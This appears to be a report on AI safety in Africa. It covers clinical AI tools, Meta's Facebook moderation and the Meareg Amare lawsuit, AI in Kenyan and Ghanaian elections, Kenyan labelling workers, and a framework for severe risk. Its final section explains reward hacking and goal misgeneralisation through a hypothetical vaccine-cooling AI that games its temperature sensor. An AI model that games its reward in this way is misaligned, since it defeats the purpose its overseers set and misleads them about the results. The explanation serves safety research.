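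### What local research found, and whether it reached developers

Penda's staff found several problems that tests on written cases would miss. They first planned to have the model check a visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change course. The tool suggested tests that the clinics did not offer. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. When Penda's team sat with clinicians during visits, they also found that the tool became very slow when many people used it at once, which their testing before launch had not revealed. They rewrote the software so that answers came back in under three seconds on average.

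A live pilot in any country would have exposed the slowness, but the other problems depended on how Penda's clinics work, and someone had to be there to see them. Native speakers could find the Tigrinya error without visiting a clinic. Of the three kinds of absence, then, missing contexts matter most for translation, while finding the problems with AI Consult required an African institution that controlled its own software and records.

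OpenAI staff helped write the Penda study, so they knew its findings firsthand. Korom and colleagues describe fixes only to Penda's prompts and software, and they report no change to GPT-4o itself. OpenAI announced Horizon 1000 six months later. If its clinics receive the tools without the coaching, they may see results closer to those of Penda's first month, when the effect on diagnosis and treatment was too small to distinguish from chance.

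The findings have also reached policymakers, partly through Bilal Mateen, the chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH. He is the corresponding author of the trial, the 2026 safety review and the Rwandan study, and sits on the United Nations panel. Having one person in all these roles is efficient, but it means that much of the evidence comes from a small group. Employees of Penda also helped write all three studies of its tool. It is unclear whether Google has corrected the translation error, though anyone who reads Tigrinya could quickly check.

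Developers also need findings from after a launch, which are expensive to collect. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, having experts check all the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid. Checking a sample would cost far less, and they suggest developing automatic checks. But in Korom and colleagues' study, physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1, rating the same kind of notes, found 22% fewer. A health ministry that relied on a model to monitor its tools could therefore overestimate how much they help.

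## Documented harms in moderation, elections and data work

The clinic studies followed defined groups of patients, so researchers could measure how often a tool helped or failed. Most of the evidence on content moderation, elections and data labelling comes instead from lawsuits, company reports and journalism. These sources can establish what happened to particular people but not how common a harm is, because people usually sue or talk to reporters when something has gone badly wrong. They also mix facts that both sides accept with claims that no court has tested.

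### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in northern Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the war between the Ethiopian government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), Facebook users posted that Meareg was Tigrayan and had links to the TPLF. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes comments calling him a "snake". Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

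According to Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*, the posts included Meareg's photo and address, and Facebook ignored his son's pleas to remove them. Foxglove, a British legal group, supports the son, Abrham Meareg, in a lawsuit against Facebook's owner, Meta. He filed it at Kenya's High Court in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International in Kenya. Tekle says that Facebook posts falsely accused him of being a TPLF agent and that he can't safely go home. The plaintiffs sued in Nairobi because Meta's contractor Sama worked there, moderating Facebook posts from much of the region.

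The case centres on the AI system that ranks posts on Facebook. It predicts which posts each user is likely to react to, comment on or share, and places those higher in the user's feed. A post accusing a neighbour of treason can attract many comments, including some from people who object to it, and the system may then show it to more users. The petitioners claim that Facebook spread incitement this way and profited from the attention. Their claim is about posts that people wrote, so the lawsuit doesn't support Segun and colleagues' statement that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened the conflict.

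The petitioners also claim that Meta moderated posts badly and protected users in Africa less well than users elsewhere. Slow moderation does more damage when a post spreads quickly. If a post has 100 views and the number doubles every six hours, it will have 400 views after 12 hours and 25,600 after 48. A team with too few Amharic speakers could therefore eventually remove every violent post, but only after many people had seen it.

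The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that the petitioners want Meta to change its algorithms, demote incitement to violence and hire enough moderators for East and Southern Africa. They also want an apology and a fund for victims. Fortune (2022) puts the amount they seek at about $2 billion, while CIVICUS's *The algorithm increases harmful content’s reach* gives $2.4 billion.

### Meta's answer and the stage of the case

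Meta has so far mainly disputed whether a Kenyan judge may hear the case. Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the High Court's ruling of 3 April 2025, sets out the arguments. Meta said that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya and that its contractor stopped moderating there in March 2023. It also argued that Kenya's constitution doesn't apply to events in Ethiopia and that Facebook's users agree to bring disputes before courts in California.

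The judge rejected these arguments because the petition concerned decisions that moderators in Kenya may have made, even if the effects reached other countries. He also found that the case raised questions important enough for a bench of at least three judges. He did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| A contractor in Kenya moderated Facebook content until March 2023 | Meta accepts this |
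| Kenya's High Court may hear the case | The High Court has ruled that it may; Meta has appealed |
| Facebook failed to remove posts that Abrham Meareg had reported | Alleged |
| The ranking system spread the posts about his father | Alleged |
| The posts led to the killing | Alleged |
| Meta gave African users weaker protection | Alleged |

About 1,300 days after the filing, Foxglove was still expecting a result "in the coming months". The High Court then scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on whether the petitioners could add new evidence, which Meta opposed. Almost four years after the case began, the court has not held a trial on the main claims. Settling the claim about ranking would probably require Meta's records of how many people saw the posts and why the system showed them.

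### Warnings before the killing

No AI safety institute existed in 2021, and AI safety research in the narrow sense had not looked for this harm. Other people had.

David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression, visited Ethiopia nearly a year before war began there in November 2020. Gathimba recounts that Kaye urged social media companies to stay in regular contact with Ethiopian civil society groups and set up fast channels for reporting dangerous posts. In *Vulnerable community identification using hate speech detection on social media* (2020), Zewdie Mossie and Jenq-Haur Wang collected Amharic posts from Facebook, trained a model to detect hate speech in them and examined which ethnic groups the hateful words targeted. Of the three groups they compared, Tigrayans were the most exposed.

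Facebook also received reports from Ethiopian organisations in its "trusted partner" programme, which lets local groups report posts directly. These organisations said that the company responded complacently, and one said that Facebook staff had told it they were not "arbiters of truth". Nothias recalls in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents, told the US Congress in 2021 that Facebook was fuelling ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Haugen argued that the documents showed the company doing little to stop it. Meta says publicly that it invests heavily in moderation and in partnerships with people who have local knowledge.

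Facebook may have had moderators who could read the posts. An organisation that joined the case on the petitioners' side told the court that the Nairobi office moderated Amharic but failed to remove posts that Abrham Meareg had reported. If so, the problem may have been too few moderators, poor rules or slow handling of reports. Hiring more Amharic speakers would fix only the first of these.

The case is poor evidence that a shortage of African research led to the killing, because Ethiopians and others had already identified the danger. None of them had the authority to change the ranking system or remove a post. Even prompt removal might not have saved Meareg, since people could have shared his photo and address elsewhere. An African institution would have made more difference if it could have required Meta to answer reports within a fixed time, or to publish how many moderators it had for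 each language.

### Detecting hate speech in African languages

Platforms receive too many posts for people to read, so they use software to find likely hate speech. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) is a set of social media posts for training and testing such software in 15 African languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, all spoken in Ethiopia. Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled each post as hateful, abusive or neither.

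Local knowledge matters because hateful posts often use ordinary words. The word "snake" is harmless in a post about a garden but dangerous in one about a Tigrayan professor. Muhammad and colleagues say that platforms have failed to act against targeted hate campaigns in the Global South, while deleting innocent posts there because they contained a flagged word. They found that detection worked much better in some languages than in others, and that training one model on several languages could improve detection in those with little data.

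Even a good detector would have trouble with posts like those about Meareg. They were dangerous because together they contained an accusation, an address and calls for haste. A comment urging people to hurry is not hate speech on its own, so software that examines one post at a time could pass it as harmless.

Detectors also create work for human moderators. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one post in 1,000 incites violence, and that a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of a million posts, it will correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 19,980, so only about 4% of the flagged posts will be dangerous. If the platform deletes everything flagged, it will silence thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. If it uses human reviewers instead, people who know the language must read nearly 21,000 posts before the dangerous ones spread. Better datasets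 therefore reduce the need for local moderators but do not eliminate it.

### AI in the Kenyan and Ghanaian elections

Much of the published discussion of AI in African elections refers to the same few cases. Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. They cite a BBC article from July 2022, a month before the vote, whose title refers to misinformation about academic qualifications. Iluobe and Selvan repeat the claim but cite Segun and colleagues, so the two papers aren't separate evidence.

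Iluobe and Selvan also mention only "altered audio clips", not AI. Altering audio doesn't require AI, because anyone with ordinary editing software can cut a sentence out of a recording or join two speeches. Bots don't necessarily use AI either, since a simple program can post the same message from hundreds of accounts. The Kenyan case may well have involved manipulation, but there is little evidence that it involved AI.

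The evidence from Ghana is better because it comes from OpenAI, the company whose product was used. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation that was trying to influence Ghana's presidential election of December 2024. Segun and colleagues describe how the group used ChatGPT to write articles and short comments, and posted the comments under its own social media posts. The comments would make the posts look more popular than they were.

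OpenAI is well placed to detect this kind of use because it can see what people ask ChatGPT to write, but it has no view of what they do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers. One detected group in Ghana is therefore weak evidence of how many others there were. The case also shows that a company in California can detect some African election interference without an African institution's help, if the people responsible use its product.

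The evidence that this material had an effect is much weaker than the evidence that it was used. Neither paper reports how many Ghanaians saw the comments or gives any evidence that they changed anyone's vote. Comments under a group's own posts mostly reach people already looking at those posts. For Kenya, Segun and colleagues state that the false stories worsened ethnic tensions but report no measurements of those tensions before and after. An effect is possible in both countries, but showing one would require knowing how many real people saw the material, whether they believed it and what they did next.

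Kenyans vote again in August 2027, which gives researchers time to plan a better study. They could interview the same voters several times during the campaign, save suspicious posts and recordings before platforms delete them, and ask the platforms for view counts. Forensic tests of the recordings could help distinguish AI-generated voices from ordinary editing. Before the campaign, a safety team could also test whether current models will write posts for fake accounts in Swahili, Kikuyu or Dholuo. Outsiders could run these tests, but Kenyan researchers would be far better at predicting which rumours are likely to turn neighbours against each other.

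### Kenyan workers and the making of safer chatbots

In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had paid Sama to have workers in Kenya label text describing sexual abuse, violence and hate. OpenAI needed thousands of labelled examples to train a detector that could remove similar text from a model's training data and catch it in ChatGPT's answers. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour. Workers told *Time* that they had to read 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, though Sama put the figure at 70. Some described lasting distress. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

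People often confuse this episode with the lawsuits over Facebook moderation, which also involve Sama but concern different work. MediaWell summarises an earlier *Time* investigation that found pay as low as $1.50 an hour among Sama's Facebook moderators. Three groups of workers have sued:

| Who sued | Work | Main claims | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, May 2022 | Moderating Facebook | Human trafficking, poor mental health support, union-busting | Ruling due in February 2026 postponed |
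| More than 180 moderators, March 2023 | Moderating Facebook | Unfair dismissal, blacklisting, low pay, psychological harm | Ruling due in February 2026 postponed |
| 30 former workers, reported in August 2026 | Labelling footage to train Meta's AI | Forced exposure to sexual and violent material, unlawful secrecy agreements | Untested allegations |

Motaung, a South African, says Sama fired him in 2019 for organising colleagues. The larger group lost their jobs when Meta moved its moderation contract from Sama to Majorel in 2023. According to MyJoyOnline, they say they lost their jobs for trying to form a union, and that Majorel then refused to consider them.

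In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial in both cases. But Muthoni (2024) reports in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* that the judges also lifted orders that had stopped Sama from making the moderators redundant, because the lower court had issued the orders without first hearing the companies. The labour court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

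The best evidence of psychological harm comes from Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who examined 140 of the moderators for the case. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* quotes his opinion that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped the work. They showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression. One moderator told the court that on his first day he saw a video of militants making five men dig their own graves before killing them.

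A professional examination is much stronger evidence than an anecdote, but everyone examined was suing, and workers in worse health may have been more likely to sue. They had also lost their jobs, which can cause depression. Comparing them with moderators who did not sue, and with people who lost other office jobs in Nairobi, would give a better estimate of how much harm the material did. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

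Pay is also in dispute. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports the moderators' claim that they earned about $2.20 an hour while people doing the same work in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. Some of that difference reflects lower wages and prices in Kenya, but these don't make the videos less disturbing or justify giving a worker in Nairobi less psychiatric care.

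### What the workers knew and could not publish

The newest of the three lawsuits is the most closely related to AI development. The 30 workers say they labelled images and sound to train Meta's AI, including footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses, and that much of what they saw was sexual or violent. They are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million.

The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that workers had told Swedish journalists about footage of people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice. Regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* says the contract supported a large share of Sama's Nairobi workforce, so losing one customer ended most of those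 jobs.

The workers had found a serious privacy problem that anyone testing the glasses for safety would want to know about. Yet they say Sama made them sign secrecy agreements, and their court filings include an exit form that bars them from discussing the work for five years. Sama told its staff that its work for Meta required confidentiality. Some secrecy is reasonable because the footage shows people's private lives, but an agreement that also stops workers from reporting the problem to a regulator or a researcher protects the company more than the people in the footage.

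Africans have thus done a lot of work on AI safety without choosing what the field studies. In a typical labelling project, the developer decides which kinds of harm to look for and writes the definitions. The contractor gives the material to workers, who apply the definitions thousands of times. The developer then trains the detector, decides how strict to make it and may publish the results. A worker in Nairobi may notice that the definitions miss a common Kenyan insult, but has no obvious way to add it. The resulting safeguards work best in English, as the tests of refusals in African languages showed.

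AfriHate's labellers also read disturbing posts and sorted them into categories, but a team that included many African researchers chose the languages and definitions and published the data for others to use. The two projects involved similar labour and differed in who controlled it. A developer could give labellers some of that control at little cost by paying experienced ones to revise the definitions, crediting them as authors and letting them report faults to an outside body.

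In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Their bargaining position is weak because a company can move the work to another contractor or country and may soon have AI do more of it. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side.

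Researchers disagree about whether such working conditions belong to AI safety. At a webinar described in EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Samuel Segun included labour exploitation in a broad account of safety. Jantina de Vries of the University of Cape Town warned that if safety absorbs ethics, people may come to see political problems as technical ones. In data labelling, for example, a company could protect workers from trauma by having a model read the worst material instead. That would solve the problem as a safety researcher might define it, but it would also end the jobs and do nothing about the pay or bargaining power of the workers who remained.

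### Fingerprints that blocked identity cards

Automated systems can also do harm slowly, through decisions that each look minor. From the 1990s, drought and poverty led many Kenyan Somalis living near the Dadaab refugee camps to register as refugees, often as children, to get food, schooling and medical care. Officials recorded their fingerprints. When they turned 18 and applied for a Kenyan identity card, a computer matched their prints to the refugee database, and the government rejected their applications. Haki na Sheria, a rights group in the Kenyan town of Garissa, documented the problem in *Biometric Purgatory* (2021). Estimates put the number affected at around 40,000.

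Without a national ID card, a Kenyan can't easily open a bank account, register a phone for mobile money, get a formal job or pass a police check. Someone who waits ten years for a card may lose a university place and a decade of wages, even though no single refusal looks like a disaster. Researchers dispute whether this kind of harm counts as a severe risk of AI.

Fingerprint matching is much older than frontier models, and here it correctly found the applicants in the refugee database. An evaluator who measured only how often the software confused two people's fingerprints could have given it a perfect score. The mistake was to treat a match as evidence that someone was not Kenyan. People in Garissa knew why that was wrong because they remembered the families who had registered for food. A researcher from the area could have warned the government before it linked the databases. But the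 people it turned away explained this to officials, many for years, and still did not get their cards. They needed a quick way to appeal and an official with the power to take their names off the refugee register.

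## Which severe risks change with the place, and which do not

No frontier AI system has yet killed thousands of people or wrecked a national economy, so claims about severe risks in Africa rest on argument rather than past cases. Ireri and colleagues, nine researchers who mostly work at African institutions, set out the most detailed argument in February 2026. They conclude that current tests may miss ways frontier models could cause disasters in countries with weak infrastructure. They also concede that misalignment works the same way everywhere, which weakens the case for a separate African theory of it.

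### The portability argument

Their case rests on the portability gap between test conditions and conditions of use. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every safety evaluation rests on assumptions about where and how people will use the system.
2. Evaluators mostly take those assumptions from wealthy countries.
3. African settings differ from wealthy ones in ways that affect severe harm.
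4. Some routes to severe harm in Africa therefore go untested.

The argument for including African researchers and contexts is much stronger for evaluations of systems in use than for tests of dangerous knowledge. Chemistry is the same in Lagos and London, so a test of whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent assumes very little about where the model will be used. But testing whether a hospital can rely on a model's advice involves many assumptions about staff, equipment and electricity.

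The claim about wealthy countries is plausible for languages, since few safety benchmarks cover African ones. For infrastructure, someone could check it by counting how many published evaluations include power cuts, missing staff or poor connections. Some evaluators test under pessimistic conditions, for example by removing a model's safeguards. If a model cannot help an attacker under those conditions, it probably cannot help one in Africa either. But removing safeguards does not show what happens when a model gives bad advice to a nurse who has nobody to consult.

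To show that African settings differ, Ireri and colleagues report that fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works most or all of the time. The continent has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, but only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries. Failures can also spread, as when a power cut stops the water pumps that a hospital depends on. But weak infrastructure sometimes lowers the risk. An attacker cannot use AI to shut down a computerised grid in a town that has none, and a clinic with paper records keeps working when its software fails. This protection will shrink as governments adopt AI in more public services, which the African Union wants them to do.

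Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that the same conditions exist outside Africa. A team testing a medical model in rural Bangladesh might find many of the faults that would matter in rural Malawi.

Even if all three premises are true, an untested route to harm may be extremely unlikely. Evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of the ways people might use a model, so every country has untested routes, and evaluators need a reason to start with African ones. Ireri and colleagues point to current plans to put frontier models into African clinics and public services. These plans are a good reason to test those systems, but they do not show that the systems are likely to cause a catastrophe. The paper recommends ways to estimate such probabilities but does not estimate any.

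### How much harm counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues define severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or a loss of 5% of a country's annual GDP. They chose a percentage because losing the same sum harms some economies far more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have used thresholds of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law on frontier AI uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that the paper cites uses 100 deaths or $1 billion.

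| Country | GDP | A $200 billion loss | A $1 billion loss | 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 6% of GDP | 0.03% of GDP | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 154% of GDP | 0.8% of GDP | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 243 times GDP | 122% of GDP | $41 million |

Britain could cover most of a $200 billion loss from its reserves of about $175 billion and borrow the rest. Kenya has about $10 billion in reserves and would probably need international help for decades after the same loss. A severe-risk threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars therefore excludes losses that could ruin almost any African country.

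The 5% rule is less of an improvement on the American laws, because a flat limit of $1 billion is stricter for any country with a GDP above $20 billion. A $2 billion loss in Kenya, for instance, would exceed the flat limit but not the 5% one. Regulators could avoid this by using whichever limit is lower.

A lower threshold would also change few decisions about a model's general abilities. A model that could help someone destroy $6.5 billion of Kenyan infrastructure could probably help them do far more damage in a richer country, so a company might catch it under its existing limits. The percentage matters most for harms confined to one country, such as the collapse of its mobile-money system.

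Ireri and colleagues adjust their economic threshold for a country's size, but not their threshold for deaths. Two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of the population of São Tomé and Príncipe, but fewer than one in 100,000 Nigerians. Treating the two thresholds differently is defensible, since a life counts equally everywhere while a country's ability to absorb a financial loss depends on its wealth.

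The paper checks its death threshold against recent atrocities. Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months, clearly qualifies. A second rule covers faster events by counting hundreds of deaths within weeks, so the November 2020 massacre in Axum, Ethiopia, also qualifies. But the short definition the paper recommends to evaluators omits this second rule, so anyone using it could dismiss a massacre on the scale of Axum as too small.

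### Amplification and suddenness

A harm has to pass two further tests to count as a severe AI risk. The first, amplification, requires that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. Courts use a similar "but-for" test to decide who is liable for an injury. The second, suddenness, requires that the harm break sharply with what came before, so that people and governments have no time to adjust.

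Ireri and colleagues limit severe risks to sudden harm that would not happen without the AI model, and they give practical reasons for both limits. Safety researchers have limited time, and controlling a model prevents little harm if the same disaster would happen without it. Ireri and colleagues also assume that a society can manage and recover from slow harm more easily than from sudden harm. A thousand deaths spread over a decade would therefore count as a social effect of AI instead of a severe risk.

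The amplification test can give odd results when several causes are each sufficient. Suppose an armed group uses an AI system and a team of paid writers to spread incitement, and either would have been enough to start a massacre. The massacre would have happened without the AI, so the massacre fails the test even though the group used AI to incite it.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Ireri and colleagues look for possible disasters by dividing each one into three parts. The hazard is the source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, and the exposure is the people and systems the hazard can reach. Their example is the World Health Organization's Global Malaria Eradication Programme, which ran from 1955 to 1969 and relied on spraying houses with insecticide.

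In their account, planners used much the same malaria eradication strategy everywhere, and it failed in Africa. The hazard was the same as elsewhere, but malaria affected very large areas, and weak health services could not treat existing cases while money went into eradication.

*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa, and that this was a main objection when governments approved the programme. *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa* (Litsios, 2015) quotes the World Health Organization's regional director, who in 1957 referred to Africa's "temporary exclusion" from the eradication plans. *The Global Health System* also says the programme left out much of sub-Saharan Africa from the outset. Planners therefore knew about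 the gap and largely postponed dealing with it. The hazard also differed, because Africa has *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that Nájera and colleagues call a highly efficient carrier.

The programme's treatment of local knowledge is a better parallel with AI testing. Its managers saw experienced malaria specialists who adapted the strategy to local conditions as a nuisance, and replaced them with new staff trained in the standard method. Expert advisers suggested figures for deciding when mass spraying could stop, such as fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year. They insisted that local experience should also guide the decision, but managers soon treated the figures as fixed thresholds. In Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training specialists, the surveillance system failed to react to four years of worsening results before an epidemic in 1968–69. AI evaluators could make the same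 mistake with a 5% rule by treating everything below it as safe.

### Incitement that spreads offline

Ireri and colleagues suggest studying how AI could harm people who never go online, for example through AI-written disinformation that spreads by radio, text message and word of mouth. In a threat model of this example, the hazard is an armed group or politician who uses a language model to write incitement. The vulnerabilities include old grievances, slow policing and a shortage of fact-checkers. The people exposed are those who hear the broadcasts or receive the messages. Social media companies would see little of the material.

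The amplification test is harder to pass here than it first appears. A radio station can reach a whole region with one script, which a person can write. AI adds more when a group wants many different text messages. Suppose the group wants a new message every day for 30 days in each of 50 districts and four languages, for a total of 6,000. Ten people writing 20 messages a day each could finish in that time. AI would make the campaign cheaper, but a well-funded group could run it without AI.

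Experts could estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a mass killing. In an invented example, AI specialists put the chance that next year's models will write convincing incitement in the relevant languages at 20%. Local conflict specialists put the chance of a mass killing at 4% without such a model and 5% with one. AI then adds 20% of one percentage point, or 0.2 points, to the risk. The estimate needs both kinds of expert because the AI specialists cannot say how close a district is to violence, and the conflict specialists may not know what the next model will be able to do.

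Researchers can also use the threat model to find remedies outside the AI company, which they would miss if they only tested the AI model's refusals. Phone operators can limit bulk messages during a crisis, and community radio stations can agree to check alarming reports before broadcasting them.

### Choosing a method and keeping tests cheap

Ireri and colleagues match methods of threat modelling to conditions that are common in Africa:

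| Condition | Main method | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting, with scenario planning | Start from what happened in similar past events, then adjust for what AI changes |
| Many people offline | Scenario planning | Imagine several futures and trace how AI could reach people indirectly |
| Few AI specialists | Structured expert elicitation | Combine outsiders' estimates of AI abilities with local estimates of the consequences |
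| Weak government | System-theoretic process analysis | Map who is supposed to control a system and look for ways that control could fail |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine methods and include local grievances and factions |

Most of these choices are sensible, but system-theoretic process analysis takes a lot of work and requires someone who knows the system well, so the governments that most need it may be the least able to do it. The overall approach also works best for familiar dangers. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out entirely new risks because they look for ways AI could magnify existing ones.

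To make testing cheaper, they recommend free tools such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute built. A team can write a test once and rerun it with different languages or working conditions. They also recommend tiered testing, in which a cheap model handles the easy cases and passes the rest to an expensive one.

Suppose a team has 10,000 answers to grade and a strong model costs two cents per answer, or $200 in all. A small model could screen all the answers for $5 and pass 2,000 to the strong model for another $40. But small models are often worse at African languages. If 500 answers are harmful and the small model wrongly clears 30% of them, 150 harmful answers will never reach the strong model. Native speakers could check 200 of the 8,000 cleared answers for $40 at the rate TukaBench paid. They would find about four harmful ones, enough to show that the small model is missing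 some.

Testing through a paid interface is cheaper than Ireri and colleagues suggest. They say a project needing 50 million output tokens, at $10 per million, could cost $6,000 a month. Those tokens would cost $500, so $6,000 would cover 12 months of the same use.

The advice to run models locally by storing each weight in four bits or fewer is too optimistic for the largest models. At four bits, a model with 70 billion weights would shrink to about 35 gigabytes, but DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, would still need about 336 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card holds. Compression can also change how a model behaves, so a team should test the version that people use.

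Detailed local testing takes time as well as money. Ireri and colleagues warn that a team that first collects new data from clinics may finish after the ministry has bought the system. A quick test with invented but realistic cases could come first, followed by a slower study in a few clinics.

### The dispute over slow harms

The suddenness test excludes most of the deployment risks that Orembo considers central. Orembo argues that these risks can threaten people's survival through "slow violence", even though each rejected loan or benefit claim looks ordinary.

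The Kenyan identity-card case would fail every part of the test. It did not involve frontier AI, and it developed over decades. If each of the roughly 40,000 people affected lost $1,000 a year for ten years, the total loss would be $400 million, far below Kenya's $6.5 billion threshold.

A larger harm could fail to count as a severe risk only because it is gradual. Suppose lenders adopt a frontier model that wrongly denies credit to five million Kenyan traders, costing each $130 a year. The annual loss would be $650 million, or 0.5% of GDP. The total would reach the 5% threshold after ten years, but the loss in any one year would not look like a disaster.

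Ireri and colleagues do not deny that such harms matter, but they leave them out of their framework because studying them takes different methods, such as following borrowers' incomes for years. This is a reasonable division of work if someone else studies those harms. If funders and evaluators adopt the definition of severe risk and pay only for work that fits it, the slow harms will get little attention.

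The assumption that slow harm is easier to manage also poorly fits the places the framework is meant to serve. Orembo's point about transparency reports implies that the assumption holds only where newspapers can expose a faulty system, courts can order a remedy and regulators can enforce it. By Ireri and colleagues' own reasoning, evaluators should not apply an assumption from wealthy countries in places where it may be false.

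Researchers who study existential risk also disagree about suddenness, so this is not a dispute between Africa and the rest of the field. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with smaller harms that build up until a society can no longer recover from a shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats incremental AI development as a possible source of existential risk in itself. Someone can therefore care mainly about catastrophe and still reject the suddenness test.

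### A broader list of African risks

Segun and colleagues use a much broader definition, with the three categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks from AI's wider effects on society. Applying the narrower tests to some of their examples shows how much the choice of definition matters.

| Risk | Category | Would it be sudden? | Is frontier AI necessary? | What depends on the place |
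|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed groups' propaganda | Malicious use | Possibly | Often not | Languages, grievances and policing |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Malicious use | Usually many small losses | Sometimes | Payment systems and refunds |
| A diagnostic tool that fails in a power cut | Malfunction | Yes, but rarely on a large scale | Depends on the tool | Electricity and staffing |
| Loss of outsourced jobs | Systemic | Probably over years | Increasingly | Reliance on call-centre and office work |
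| Emissions from data centres | Systemic | No | In part | Who suffers, but not the cause |
| Dependence on foreign providers | Systemic | It builds slowly but could end suddenly | Increasingly | Whether alternatives exist |

Few of these would clearly qualify as severe. According to Segun and colleagues, outsourced office work brings Ghana about $200 million a year, which is well under 1% of its GDP. Losing all of it would hurt many families, but the loss would be far below the 5% threshold.

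The link between AI and some of the environmental harms is also weak. Segun and colleagues mention Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra that receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, but most such waste comes from ordinary devices. They also cite a projection that AI will add up to 1.7 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2030. That is under 1% of the world's emissions over those years, a real but small contribution to climate change, which hits Africa especially hard. Researchers do not need to be in Africa to measure this contribution, and most of the remedies would have to be applied where the data centres are.

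Dependence on foreign providers shows a weakness in the suddenness test. A health ministry might spend ten years building its clinics around one company's model and see no harm. If the company or its government then cut off access, thousands of clinics could lose the tool in a day. An evaluator looking only for sudden events might notice the cut-off but overlook the ten years in which the ministry could have arranged an alternative. African governments' official documents seldom discuss such structural risks, although Iluobe and Selvan note that Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country.

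### Why misalignment has no African mechanism

Ireri and colleagues also asked whether misalignment itself could arise in a distinctly African way. They concluded that it could not, after examining the training method, the model's structure and the data, which together determine what a model learns.

Training adjusts a model's weights to increase a score. The mathematics is the same everywhere, and developers in Africa use the same basic model designs as developers elsewhere. The data vary, since African languages, customs and living conditions differ from those in most training text. But Ireri and colleagues argue that this changes which examples a model sees without creating a new way for learning to go wrong. Further training on African data does not create one either.

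In reward hacking, a model finds a way to raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Suppose engineers train an AI system to keep vaccines cold and reward it for low readings on a refrigerator's temperature sensor. The system learns to blow cold air onto the sensor while the vaccines stay warm, and it earns a high score because the engineers rewarded the sensor's reading rather than the temperature of the vaccines.

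In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the model learns the wrong goal, because the right and wrong goals gave the same results in training. Suppose the engineers check the vaccines themselves and reward the system only when the vaccines are cold. The sensor works throughout training, so the system learns to keep the reading low. Later, a power surge leaves the sensor stuck at a low reading. The system does nothing as the vaccines warm up, because the low reading still meets the goal it learned.

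Moving the system to an African clinic could expose this fault through distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. If the sensor sticks once in 10,000 hours in the training hospital, a 100-hour test there has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If it sticks once in 50 hours at a clinic with poor electricity, the same test has an 87% chance. The fault was in the system before the move, and it could appear in any country where a sensor sticks.

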